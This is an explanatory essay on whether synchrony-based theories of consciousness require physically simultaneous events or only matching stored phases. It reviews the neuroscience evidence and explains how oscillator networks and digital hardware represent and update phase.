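# Physical simultaneity and represented phase in clocked digital computers

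## Neural synchrony and the theories of consciousness that rely on it

Neurons often fire in rhythm, and groups of neurons in distant parts of the brain can synchronize their rhythms. Since about 1990, several neuroscientists have proposed that this synchrony is related to consciousness. Some think it helps the brain combine activity from many areas into a single scene. Others have looked for it when a person becomes aware of a word or a face. A *timing-based theory* is any theory of consciousness that gives synchrony, or another timing relation among neural events, an essential role.

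Digital computers raise a difficulty for such theories. A programmer can simulate oscillating neurons by storing a number, the *represented phase*, for each neuron's position in its cycle. These numbers can match exactly even though the chip computes them one after another. The computations then lack *physical simultaneity*, which is occurrence at the same real time, either exactly or within a stated tolerance. Whether a theory built on synchrony requires physical simultaneity or only matching represented phases depends on what each theorist thinks synchrony does and on what neuroscientists measure when they report it.

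### Oscillation, phase and synchrony

A neuronal oscillation is a periodic change in the excitability of a population of neurons (how readily they fire). According to *Brain rhythms in cognition*, a position paper by 35 researchers (Keitel, Keitel et al., 2025), the simplest circuit that produces one is a loop of excitatory and inhibitory cells, in which a burst of excitation triggers the inhibition that ends it. Researchers sort these rhythms into frequency bands, and most of the work on consciousness concerns the beta band, roughly 14 to 30 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), and the gamma band, from 30 to about 120 Hz.

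Phase is how far an oscillation has advanced through its cycle, given as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. Take a rhythm of 40 Hz. One cycle lasts a fortieth of a second, or 25 milliseconds. If a second population oscillates at the same frequency but reaches its peak 5 milliseconds later, it lags by a fifth of a cycle, which is 72 degrees. In general:

phase difference = 360° × frequency × time lag

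The same 5 milliseconds is only 18 degrees in a 10 Hz rhythm. Someone who knows only that two populations are 72 degrees apart therefore cannot work out how many milliseconds separate their peaks.

Phase-locking means that the phase difference between two oscillations stays constant. Two neural populations that oscillate at 40 Hz and stay 72 degrees apart are phase-locked, even though their peaks never coincide. Populations at 40 and 41 Hz are not phase-locked, because the faster one gains a full cycle every second, so their peaks coincide only once a second. Synchrony, in the strict sense, is a stable phase difference close to zero, but neuroscientists often use the word more loosely. Keitel and colleagues, for instance, count two oscillators as synchronised either when their peaks and troughs align or when they show statistically significant coupling.

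The loose usage has a practical source, because a standard measure of neural synchrony does not distinguish a constant lag from no lag at all. This measure is the phase-locking value. For each of N repetitions of a trial, the experimenter takes the phase difference between two recording sites, treats it as an arrow of length one pointing in that direction, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result:

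PLV = | (1/N) Σ exp(i(φ₁ − φ₂)) |

If the phase difference is 72 degrees on every trial, all the arrows point the same way and the value is 1, as it would be for a difference of zero. If the differences scatter evenly around the circle, the arrows cancel and the value is 0. A high value is therefore evidence of a consistent phase difference across trials, but not that anything happened at the same instant.

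The phase of a neural oscillation matters because neurons' excitability varies over the cycle. Keitel and colleagues trace this idea to Bishop, who in 1933 applied periodic stimuli to a rabbit's optic nerve and saw the size of the cortical response rise and fall rhythmically. A signal that arrives when its target is excitable has more effect than the same signal half a cycle later, which at 40 Hz is a difference of 12.5 milliseconds.

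### Binding and the 40 Hz hypothesis

Theorists first used synchrony to explain feature binding, the grouping of separately processed features into one object. Different neurons in the visual cortex respond to colour, shape and motion. A red square next to a green circle excites cells for red, green, square and circle, and so does a green square next to a red circle, so a list of the active cells doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) made the general objection that the conventional theory had "no way to express relations between active cells".

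Von der Malsburg's solution was to have synapses switch rapidly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, controlled by correlations in the fine timing of the signals. Cells with correlated signals would form a temporary group, and moments later the same cells could join a different one. Perception seems to need that kind of flexibility. *Bi-Stable Perception*, a 2022 review, gives the example of a big orange T made of small x's, in which a viewer can see the T, a single x, or just a pattern of lines, with no change in the stimulus. Von der Malsburg offered correlated timing as a mechanism in a theory of brain function in general, rather than of consciousness in particular.

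Wolf Singer's group recorded from the visual cortex of cats. *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* reports that fast oscillations in separate columns of cortex, and even in separate hemispheres, synchronised in a way that reflected global properties of the stimulus, which suggested a solution to the binding problem. It also traces the step to consciousness directly to these recordings. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) then proposed that attention briefly binds all the neurons that respond to the features of one object by generating "semi-synchronous" oscillations, probably at 40 to 70 Hz, which would activate a short-term memory. The proposal became known as the 40 Hz hypothesis.

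Synchrony has two roles in Crick and Koch's 1990 proposal. It is a mechanism, one step on the way from attention to memory. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, a 2017 review, also describes gamma synchrony in the hypothesis as a neural correlate of conscious perception. In this field, a neural correlate is the minimal set of neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a given experience. By 2003, in *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch no longer thought synchronised firing at 40 Hz was sufficient. They suggested instead that it helps one coalition of neurons win its competition against others. On this view synchrony supports consciousness, but a coalition might conceivably win without it.

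Singer and his colleague Andreas Engel kept to a stronger version. In a 2001 review, they suggested that synchrony with millisecond precision may be crucial for conscious processing, and they connected it with arousal, scene segmentation, attentional selection, and working memory. Their claim is still about a mechanism, but one that consciousness would require. It also explicitly concerns precision in real time, unlike most later formulations.

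### Communication, broadcasting and integration

Pascal Fries, who had worked with Singer, used synchrony to explain how neurons transmit information rather than how they represent it. His communication-through-coherence hypothesis starts from the rhythmic rise and fall of neurons' excitability. Two populations exchange information most effectively when their rhythms keep a stable phase relation, because the sender's spikes then reach the receiver at predictable moments when it is ready to respond. Changing the phase relation allows or blocks communication without any change in the wiring. The hypothesis bears on consciousness only if a further theory makes consciousness depend on communication between distant areas.

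Global workspace theory is one theory that relies on neural synchrony. Its proponents hold that many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel, and that a content becomes conscious when a widely connected network, with important nodes in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, "ignites" into self-sustaining activity and makes that content available to the rest of the brain. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) explains that early versions of the theory treated long-distance synchrony as necessary but not sufficient for conscious access, and did not specify a frequency. Proponents identify the conscious state with the global availability of the information. On this view, synchrony is part of the process that makes the information available, and experimenters can use it as a marker that the process has occurred.

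Integrated information theory links synchrony to consciousness even more loosely, treating synchrony only as a marker. Its proponents identify an experience with a structure of causes and effects among the parts of a system. They expect synchrony because of an additional argument, which Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Areas bound by such causal relations should share inputs and outputs, and areas that do should show increased phase synchrony.

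Few of these authors treat synchrony as part of what consciousness is. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, comes closer than most. He conjectures that felt experience depends on a combination of point-to-point signalling between cells and large-scale electrical patterns, including synchronised oscillations. On his view, a machine that merely kept a record of such patterns would lack something that matters for experience.

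### Seen and unseen words

For a link between synchrony and awareness, later writers most readily cite *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* (Melloni, Molina and colleagues, 2007). Fifteen volunteers were shown a word for 33 milliseconds, with a masking pattern before and after it, and then had to decide whether a second word was the same. The brightness of the masks determined whether the first word was visible. The volunteers answered correctly 94.5% of the time when it was visible and 52.2% of the time when it was not, which does not differ from guessing.

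The brain still processed the invisible words. In a separate test, twenty people responded 15 milliseconds faster to a word related to an unseen word than to an unrelated one. At first, the strength of the gamma oscillations on the scalp did not differ between visible and invisible words, but the phase relation between sites did. From 80 to 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, phase-locking at 50 to 57 Hz, averaged over all pairs of 64 electrodes, was higher for visible words. Many of the locked pairs joined sites at the back of the head with sites at the front. The increase in phase-locking was the earliest difference between seeing and not seeing that the experiment detected, and it lasted only around 100 milliseconds.

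The result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.044), and the design was correlational. The experimenters left open whether the early synchrony is the neural correlate of awareness or only triggers the later processes that give rise to awareness.

Tissue and skull conduct electrical signals almost instantly, so a single source can reach two electrodes at once and produce false synchrony with zero lag. Melloni and colleagues addressed this problem by showing that the phase differences they recorded did not centre on zero and scattered considerably. At these frequencies a cycle lasts 17.5 to 20 milliseconds, so a lag of a quarter of a cycle separates the peaks by 4 to 5 milliseconds. Scalp phase also depends on the orientation of the source, so nobody can convert such lags directly into delays between neurons. The phase differences make the result credible as a finding about the brain, but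 they also make it evidence for phase-locking and only weak evidence that conscious perception needs events to coincide.

Gaillard and colleagues ran a similar comparison with electrodes inside the brains of ten patients with epilepsy. Words appeared for 29 milliseconds, with or without a mask after them. Across 1,283 pairs of electrodes, unmasked words produced a clear rise in phase synchrony and masked words produced no significant change. But the rise was in the beta band, 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word, and gamma synchrony did not increase. In both experiments, long-distance phase relations strengthened when people saw a word, but the frequency differed, and in some comparisons the timing differed by several hundred milliseconds. These differences make it harder to argue that a particular rhythm is the signature of consciousness. Gaillard and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness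 of masking that affects both experiments. Masking degrades the word as well as hiding it, and people can do the task properly only when they see the word.

### The Cogitate test

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium tested synchrony in a much larger experiment. It brought together proponents of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, who agreed in advance on predictions that neutral laboratories would check. The consortium tested 256 people with three recording methods, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025). Participants looked at plainly visible images, such as faces and letters, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

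Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) had recorded each side's predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Both sides expected synchrony, but between different brain regions. When someone sees a face, for example, a region of visual cortex specialised for faces becomes active. Workspace theorists predicted that this region would synchronise with the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theorists predicted that it would synchronise with early visual areas at the back of the brain, and that the synchrony would last as long as the experience.

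The sustained synchrony at the back of the brain did not appear. Gibbons and colleagues report partial support for the workspace prediction because they found some long-range "dynamic functional connectivity" between prefrontal and sensory areas. That term covers activity in two areas varying together over time, which is a weaker finding than a stable phase relation.

The headlines overstated how clearly this result damages timing-based theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) points out that recurrent processing theory, which locates consciousness in feedback within the sensory cortex, shares the failed prediction, so the result counts against a type of prediction more than against one theory. Integrated information theorists could also stop inferring synchrony from shared connections and keep their account of what experience is. The test also had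 no condition in which people failed to see the stimulus. It measured whether synchrony persists while people go on seeing something, whereas the 2007 experiment had found a burst of about a tenth of a second at the start. Cogitate's result therefore doesn't affect a theory on which brief synchrony lets a content into consciousness, but it counts against one on which synchrony sustains the experience from moment to moment.

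Gibbons and colleagues plan to repeat the comparison in macaques and mice, using probes that record single neurons. This should let them measure directly how spikes line up with local rhythms, which scalp recordings cannot do.

### Objections to binding by synchrony

Long before Cogitate, some neuroscientists doubted that the brain uses synchrony in this way. The best-known critique, Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon's *Synchrony Unbound* (1999), argued that the binding hypothesis was incomplete. Synchronised firing might label the cells that belong to one object, but the hypothesis did not explain how the brain first works out which cells those are. Shadlen and Movshon also thought the hypothesis placed binding too early in visual processing. Deciding which parts of a scene belong together takes a good deal of interpretation, which suggests a late stage, while much of the evidence for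 synchrony came from early visual cortex.

Their other main objection concerned decoding. A cortical neuron receives a dense stream of spikes from very many inputs, and many of those spikes coincide by chance. Shadlen and Movshon doubted that the neuron could pick out the meaningful coincidences and treat them as a special code. They also considered the experimental support for the hypothesis indirect at best.

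Singer replied in the same issue of *Neuron*. He answered the first objection by arguing that connections within the cortex do the grouping, since they favour combinations of features that usually go together, and that synchrony expresses the result. He answered the decoding objection by arguing that a neuron needs no special decoder, because spikes arriving together drive it more effectively than the same number spread out in time. The strength of this second reply depends on how sharply real neurons detect coincidences, which is an empirical question. Defenders could also cite recordings from cats that saw a different image with each eye, where gamma synchrony tracked which image the cat perceived.

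These replies show that the brain could use synchrony but not that it does, and some later evidence counts against Singer's hypothesis. Keitel and colleagues name two further challenges to it. Supratim Ray and John Maunsell found in 2010 that gamma frequency in the monkey visual cortex varies with the contrast of the stimulus, so parts of a single object can produce rhythms at different frequencies, which drift apart in phase. Pieter Roelfsema argued in 2023 that a raised firing rate can mark the cells that belong together without oscillation.

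Communication through coherence faces a similar problem. Keitel and colleagues describe an alternative model, by Schneider and others in 2021, in which signals from a rhythmic sender produce coherence in the receiving area by arriving there. Coherence is then a result of communication and does not help cause it. If the model is right, a system could have the communication without the coherence, and anyone searching for synchrony in a machine would be searching for a side effect. The dispute is unresolved, but it weakens the claim that consciousness depends on synchrony much more than the claim that synchrony is a useful marker.

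### From brains to stored numbers

All of these theories are about brains, where experimenters extract phase from recordings of real events. If two neural populations are both at the peak of their oscillation, both are highly excitable at the same physical time. Agreement in phase and coincidence in time occur together, so neither Crick and Koch nor the workspace theorists had reason to specify which they meant.

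Engineers build artificial networks that store phases as values, and *Selective Synchronization Attention*, a 2026 paper about one such network, presents it as a direct implementation of communication through coherence. By contrast, Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, cites the 2007 experiment on seen and unseen words to support the view that the events behind a conscious moment must occur together in real time, although the phase differences in that experiment did not centre on zero. Both papers draw on neuroscience that was never meant to separate the phase relation between events from the events themselves. The theories of synchrony do not settle whether a phase stored as a number would satisfy them if it had the right relations to other numbers and the right influence on what the system does next.

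## How a digital computer stores and updates phase

A digital computer stores a phase as it stores any other number, as a pattern of bits. Researchers have built two main kinds of network that use such numbers. In a complex-valued network, phase is an angle attached to each unit's activity. It shows which units belong together and need not go through a cycle. In a network of Kuramoto oscillators, each phase changes over many small steps, influenced by the others. Some recent networks combine the two approaches, and at least one computes what its designers call synchronization without storing any phases.

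### Phase as an angle

One can picture a complex number as an arrow on a plane, with a length and a direction. In *Neuronal Synchrony in Complex-Valued Deep Networks*, Reichert and Serre (2013) used the length to represent a neuron's average firing rate and the direction to represent its phase, meaning when its activity peaks within some interval. An artificial neuron, or unit, normally adds up the numbers it receives from other units, each multiplied by a weight for the strength of the connection. In Reichert and Serre's networks, it adds arrows instead. Two arrows of length 1 make an arrow of length 2 if they point the same way and cancel if they point in opposite directions. Units with matching phases therefore have more effect on the next unit, as Singer expected of spikes that arrive together.

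Complete cancellation is unrealistic, because strong excitation should excite a neuron somewhat even when its timing is poor. Reichert and Serre therefore averaged the length of the summed arrow with the plain sum of the lengths:

output = f( ½ |Σ wⱼzⱼ| + ½ Σ wⱼ|zⱼ| )

Here zⱼ is the arrow from unit j, wⱼ is the weight of its connection, and f is the function that turns a unit's total input into its output. For two inputs of length 1 and weight 1, the total is 2 if the phases match, about 1.71 if they are 90 degrees apart, and 1 if they are opposite. An input with the opposite phase to a stronger group contributes nothing, because it shortens the summed arrow by as much as it adds to the plain sum. Changing the phase can therefore switch a connection off without changing its weight, much as Fries proposed for communication between brain areas.

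Reichert and Serre trained ordinary networks without phases, then converted the units to complex numbers, gave the input units random phases and ran each network on an image for about 100 iterations. In one test, the images contained six vertical and six horizontal bars. Units along the same bar often settled on the same phase, and different bars tended to have different phases, although no unit in the hidden layer received input from a whole bar. The conversion did not work reliably on every network. The phases settled over the iterations but did not cycle, because the units had no frequency of their own.

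Löwe, Lippe and colleagues (2022) also eliminated the iterations in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*. Their autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, gives every pixel a phase of 0 and passes the image through its layers once. Each layer shifts the phases by an amount learned in training. Although the training rewarded only accurate brightness, the network came to assign different phases to different objects. It separated two simple shapes perfectly, scoring 1.000 on a scale where 0 is chance. With four shapes per image the score fell to 0.669, so the method can separate only a few objects.

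Nothing in this network oscillates, and its phases have no frequency or duration. The only trace of timing is that adding the same angle to every input phase turns every output phase by that angle and changes nothing else. Löwe and colleagues justify this property by analogy with the brain, where the moment at which a stimulus arrives should influence when it is processed but not how. In the network, that "moment" is an angle in the input and does not depend on when the program runs.

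### The Kuramoto equation

To model a rhythm, a programmer needs phases that advance. The standard model is the Kuramoto equation:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The phase of oscillator i is θᵢ, and ωᵢ is its natural frequency, the rate at which it would advance alone. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is the strength with which oscillator j acts on oscillator i. The sine is zero when the two phases agree. If j is slightly ahead and the coupling is positive, the sine term is positive and i speeds up, so the phases draw together. Negative coupling pushes them apart. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, cite a result by Eugene Izhikevich that, under certain conditions, the equation describes neurons that fire periodically and influence one another by pulses.

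The equation describes continuous change. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, contrast physical oscillators, whose phases evolve continuously, with digital computers, which work in discrete increments. To solve the equation digitally, a programmer chooses a short interval Δt and treats the rate of change as constant for that long:

θᵢ(new) = θᵢ + Δt × [ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)]

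This is Euler's method, and applying it once to every oscillator is an update step. Other methods are more accurate. *Solving Sudoku using oscillatory neural networks* (2025) describes a simulation that uses an adaptive Runge–Kutta solver. Such a solver evaluates the equation several times within each step, estimates the error, and tries again with a shorter step if the error is too large. Steps can therefore cover different amounts of simulated time, and the processor computes some phases that never become part of the simulated history.

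Programmers can also simulate transmission delays. In *KuraNet*, Ricci, Jung and colleagues (2021) trained a network to choose couplings that would make oscillators synchronize. In one experiment, they added delays, measured in Euler steps, to the signals between oscillators. With a delay of 21 steps, the program looks up the phase that the other oscillator had 21 steps earlier, so no signal in the hardware has to travel for the corresponding time.

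A stored phase can stay constant while the oscillator it represents is supposed to keep cycling. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti define phase as the shift of an oscillation relative to a fixed reference. If all the oscillators have the same natural frequency, a programmer can leave that frequency out and store only the shifts, which stop changing once the population has synchronized.

Ricci and colleagues measure synchrony by averaging arrows, as in the phase-locking value, but they average over the oscillators at one time instead of over repeated trials:

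R = | (1/n) Σⱼ exp(iθⱼ) |

Two oscillators that stay 72 degrees apart have a phase-locking value of 1 but an R of 0.81. R reaches 1 only when all the phases are equal, so it measures synchrony in the strict sense. R does not depend on when the processor computed each phase.

### Vector oscillators and recent networks

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, extended the Kuramoto model so that it could serve as a building block for large networks. Each of their oscillators, xᵢ, is a vector of length one with N components, which one can think of as a point on a sphere. It changes in two stages:

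Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj( cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ )

xᵢ(new) = (xᵢ + γΔxᵢ) / |xᵢ + γΔxᵢ|

The matrix Ωᵢ rotates the oscillator and acts as its natural frequency. The vector cᵢ comes from the image or the previous layer and pulls the oscillator in a particular direction, and the matrices Jᵢⱼ hold the couplings. Proj removes the part of the total pull that points along xᵢ, leaving only the part that turns the oscillator. The program multiplies the change by the step size γ, adds it to xᵢ, and rescales the result to length one. Fanaskov and Oseledets show that with two components the vector equation reduces to the ordinary Kuramoto equation.

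Miyato and colleagues set the step size γ by training, along with the couplings, so a step does not correspond to any particular number of milliseconds. The number of steps determines how much computation the network does. They trained one network to solve Sudoku puzzles in 16 steps. Giving it more steps raised the share it solved of puzzles harder than those in its training set from 17% to 52%.

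Fanaskov and Oseledets thought that this design mixed oscillators with standard network layers without enough theoretical justification. In their own model, a standard unit represents how intensely a neuron fires but not when, while an oscillator responds only to differences in phase. They coupled the two kinds of unit and proved that, under certain conditions, the whole system has a single energy function that never increases.

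Two later papers use these oscillators in other settings. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) keeps the update rule of Miyato and colleagues, applies it a fixed number of times per layer, and studies resistance to images altered to fool a network. *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) describes a network in which vector oscillators generate rhythms that gate a lower layer of simulated spiking neurons, which in turn supply phase lags to the oscillators. This network is closer to the brain than most such models because it has both a rhythm and separate spikes that the rhythm controls, but both exist in simulated time.

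Nunley (2026), in *Kuramoto Attention*, put phases into a language model. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a set of phases. In a language model, attention sets how much each earlier token influences the current one, and Nunley uses these attention weights as the couplings in a Kuramoto step. Each layer performs one synchronization step, so network depth takes the place of time. The natural frequencies act on the distance between tokens in the text. The model predicts the next token by finding the one whose stored phases align best with the current phases. On computer code, it did slightly better than a matched conventional model at 5 million parameters, by 0.010 bits per byte, and slightly worse at 1 million.

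The network in *Selective Synchronization Attention* computes the strength of synchronization between tokens directly from a formula, instead of simulating synchronization step by step. "Synchronization" here refers to a quantity with no time course.

Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, store no phases. Their network works through a series of internal steps, or ticks, and records how active each neuron is at each tick. For each chosen pair of neurons, it multiplies the two activities tick by tick and combines the products. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, writes the result as a running average:

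Sᵢⱼ = (1/t) Σ zᵢ(τ) zⱼ(τ), summed over ticks τ = 1 to t

If both neurons have activities of 1, 0, 1, 0 over four ticks, S is 0.5. If the second has 0, 1, 0, 1, S is 0, even though each neuron is as active as before. The network uses these values to produce its answer and to select which part of the image to attend to next. S also rises when the activities are larger, so it doesn't measure timing alone.

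Hannagan analysed a version that spends 50 ticks on a single unchanging image. Its neurons peaked at ticks spread over almost the whole run, forming a travelling wave. The quantity the network relies on is called synchronization, even though its neurons mostly peak at different ticks. Darlow and colleagues describe the process as "decoupled from external timing", which is true of every network discussed here.

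### Whether the network uses its own phases

In many of these experiments, the last step is a separate clustering program that sorts the stored phases into groups and colours the image by group. This program divides the scene into objects, though the pictures can suggest that the network did. If the phases had no effect until the program read them, they would be a poor match for theories in which synchrony affects processing in the brain.

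Most of the networks pass this test, some more clearly than others. Reichert and Serre used a clustering method called k-means to pick out individual objects, and they had to specify the number of objects in advance. But the phases had already affected how strongly the units drove one another before that step. Löwe and colleagues used k-means only to evaluate the result. When they removed the part of each layer that weakens inputs with the wrong phase, the separation score on the two-shape images fell from 1.000 to 0.074. The error in reconstructing the image, which involves no clustering, rose about tenfold, which is good evidence that the network relied on its phases to reconstruct images.

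*Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* (Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Its network, KomplexNet, uses Kuramoto steps to set the phases of complex-valued units, then identifies the two handwritten digits in an image without a clustering program. The phases start at random, and the network initially does worse than an ordinary one. It overtakes the ordinary network after seven steps, or after five if later layers can send feedback to the first. The amplitudes in the first layer come from the image and don't change between steps, so the improvement must come from the phases.

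KomplexNet's training used masks that showed which pixels belonged to which digit. Its phases mark individual objects rather than categories, so a nine in one image can have a different phase from a nine in another. This fits the binding hypothesis, in which a shared phase means only "part of the same thing."

Miyato and colleagues built a readout into their network. It takes weighted sums of the oscillators and passes the lengths of those sums to the next layer. These lengths can stay the same when all the oscillators rotate together, so that only the oscillators' relative directions matter. Miyato and colleagues still used a clustering program to test whether the network had found the objects in an image, but they applied it to the features that the readout produced. Nunley's language model computes its answers from phase alignment, and the network of Darlow and colleagues computes its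 answers from S, so neither needs clustering.

KuraNet, by contrast, depends on something outside the system to read its output. Its oscillators act on one another, but the output is the grouping of their final phases, and no later part of the system responds to that grouping. The simulation in *Solving Sudoku using oscillatory neural networks* likewise returns a list of phases, and their final values encode the solution.

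### Registers, clock cycles and parallel lanes

A digital chip keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, which are rows of one-bit memory cells, often 32 or 64 to a row. The clock is an electrical signal that alternates between a low and a high voltage, and one period is a clock cycle. In a typical design, each register copies the value at its input when the clock rises and holds that value until the next rise. Between rises, the logic circuits compute the next values. The clock has to be slow enough for the slowest circuit to finish before the next rise.

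The clock signal takes time to travel, so it reaches some registers slightly later than others. Engineers call this difference clock skew. Because of it, registers that a chip's designers intend to change at the same instant do so only within a tolerance.

The processor's clock is a physical oscillation, separate from the one the program simulates. One update of a Kuramoto oscillator takes many clock cycles, because the processor has to fetch the phases, subtract them, compute a sine, multiply, add and store the result. If a chip with a 1 GHz clock simulates a 40 Hz oscillation in real time, 25 million clock cycles pass during each simulated cycle. The clock paces the circuits the same way whether or not the stored phases agree. A simulated peak does not correspond to a high voltage, because the phase at the peak is stored as a pattern of high and low bits, like any other phase.

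In serial execution, one processor updates the oscillators one after another. A graphics processor can update many at once, in parallel lanes. Each update can run as a thread, which is a single sequence of instructions. In the university lecture *HY425 L12 GPU*, Papaefstathiou describes the basic group of threads, called a warp, as a set that executes the same instruction on different data. A warp in the lecture's example has 32 threads. With one thread per oscillator, a network of 10,000 oscillators, the larger of the two sizes that Ricci and colleagues tested, needs 313 warps. The processor may not be able to run them all at once.

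NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, part of the documentation for its graphics processors, explains what happens in that case. The programmer groups the threads into blocks, and the hardware assigns the blocks to its processing units in no guaranteed order. With some exceptions, the program must work whether the blocks run in parallel or in series, so a thread should not depend on results from another block in the same batch of work. The programmer of an oscillator network therefore does not normally decide which oscillators change at the same physical moment. The same program may update two synchronized oscillators together on a large chip and at different times on a small one.

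The order of execution affects when the chip writes each phase to memory, but each new value stays there while the processor computes the rest. Once the last update of a step is complete, memory holds all the new phases at the same time.

### Simulated time and wall-clock time

A simulation's progress can be measured in simulated time, update steps, or wall-clock time. Simulated time is the time variable in the model. At each update step, the program advances all the variables, and in a fixed-step method simulated time advances by Δt, which the programmer chooses. Wall-clock time is how long the hardware takes. The wall-clock time per step depends on the speed of the machine and on what else it is doing.

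Take a 40 Hz oscillation again. One cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so if each step covers 1 millisecond of simulated time, a cycle takes 25 steps, and the phase advances by 14.4 degrees per step. A second oscillator that lags by 72 degrees reaches its peak five steps later. In the model, the lag is always 5 milliseconds. In the room where the computer stands, it could be almost anything:

| Wall-clock time for one 40 Hz cycle | Wall-clock time per step | Wall-clock time between the two peaks |
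|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 40 nanoseconds | 200 nanoseconds |
| 25 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 5 milliseconds |
| 1 hour | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 12 minutes |

The stored phases go through the same sequence of values in all three runs, so any measure that uses only those values, including R, gives the same results.

If the two oscillators are exactly in phase, they reach their peaks in the same step, but their updates need not be simultaneous. In the run that takes an hour, a serial processor could update one oscillator at the beginning of the step and the other more than two minutes later. In the fastest run, two oscillators that are half a cycle out of phase reach their peaks only half a microsecond apart, which would be nearly simultaneous for a neuron. Represented phase and wall-clock timing therefore cannot be inferred from each other.

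### Two oscillators, updated in different orders

If the wall-clock time of an update doesn't matter to the stored phases, something else has to determine the result. A calculation with two oscillators shows what it is. Oscillator A has a phase of 0 and oscillator B a phase of 1 radian, which is about 57 degrees. They have no natural frequency and pull on each other equally, and the coupling multiplied by the step size is 0.5. If both updates use the old phases, the results are:

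A: 0 + 0.5 × sin(1 − 0) = 0.421

B: 1 + 0.5 × sin(0 − 1) = 0.579

A single processor can compute A's new phase first, store it separately, and then compute B's new phase from A's old phase of 0. Two processors that compute A and B at the same time get the same results. Programmers call this synchronous updating. The term refers to which values the updates use, so the arithmetic does not have to be simultaneous.

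Now suppose that the program overwrites A's phase as soon as it has the new one. When it comes to B, it finds 0.421 where 0 used to be:

B: 1 + 0.5 × sin(0.421 − 1) = 0.726

The phases after one step are now 0.421 for A and 0.726 for B. If the program updates B first, they are 0.274 and 0.579. Overwriting therefore makes the result depend on the order of the updates. Using the old values for both updates removes this dependence, apart from small rounding differences that can appear when a processor adds up the influence of many oscillators in a different order.

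Both schemes bring the pair into synchrony. If the program computes both updates from the old values, A gains as much as B loses, so their average stays at 0.5, and both phases round to 0.500 after a second step. If it overwrites A first in every step, the phases meet at about 0.62. R approaches 1 in either case, and a readout that ignores a shared rotation would not distinguish the two outcomes. The difference could matter in a larger network, because it changes the pair's phase relative to a third oscillator.

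On a graphics processor, a programmer would usually keep two lists, one for the old phases and one for the new, and swap them after each step. Every update then reads from the old list, so the blocks can run in any order. With only one list, a block could read another block's phases either before or after they were updated, and the same program could produce different results on different runs. Physical timing would then affect the simulation, but only by determining which value each update reads from memory.

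## What it means for neural events to be simultaneous

When neuroscientists call two spikes synchronous, they are referring to real time, unlike programmers who call an update synchronous. The word doesn't specify how close together in time the spikes must be or where to measure them. The place matters because a spike, the brief electrical pulse one neuron uses to signal others, can take several milliseconds to cross the brain. Two spikes can therefore be simultaneous where they start but not where they arrive, or the reverse.

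### Four notions of simultaneity

Exact simultaneity means that two events in different places happen with no difference in time. No experimenter could confirm it, because every clock has limited precision, but a theorist could still hold that consciousness requires it.

Experimenters can check whether neural events occur within a tolerance of each other, such as a millisecond. Chip designers set a tolerance for clock skew because a register that changes too late passes on the wrong value. A tolerance for neurons needs a reason too, and the obvious one is that a larger difference in timing would change how some other neuron responds. A theorist must also say whether the tolerance applies to pairs or to the whole group. If neuron A fires within a millisecond of B, and B within a millisecond of C, then A and C may be 2 milliseconds apart.

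Signals from neurons that fire at different times can arrive at a receiver together, and whether they do depends on the receiver. Suppose that signals from neuron A take 3 milliseconds to reach a receiver and signals from neuron B take 8. For the signals to arrive together, B has to fire 5 milliseconds before A, which in a 40 Hz rhythm is a phase difference of 72 degrees. At a second receiver, 8 milliseconds from A and 3 from B, the same two signals would arrive 10 milliseconds apart.

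In models and computers, events can be simultaneous in the sense that they belong to the same update step. Two simulated oscillators peak in the same step if the program gives their peaks the same simulated time, even if the hardware computes them at different times. In *Synchronization and the unity of consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Alexander Pruss applied a similar idea to experience by imagining a conscious computer that represents red in one part and the note middle C in another. The computer perceives the two together if an electrical signal from the same tick of its clock reaches both parts. The signal reaches the more distant part later, so events at different physical times can be simultaneous in what Pruss calls "computer time".

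In *Relativity, brains and the unity of consciousness* (2020), Pruss compares two levels of time in a computer. An assembly-language programmer can treat time as a series of discrete steps in which the logic takes no time, while a circuit designer has to remember the continuous time underneath. A materialist could suppose that the mind has a discrete timeline, but only if the brain has some global process like a clock signal, which Pruss doubts. Pruss's clock tick is still a physical signal that two parts of a computer both receive. An update step, however, can last many ticks, and the variables in it need not share any signal of their own.

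### Events and states

All four notions concern events, which happen at particular times, rather than states, which last. If a computer writes one number to memory at 10:00 and another at 10:02, the two writes are two minutes apart, but from 10:02 onwards both numbers are in memory at the same time. If something overwrites the first number at 10:01, the two numbers are never in memory at the same time.

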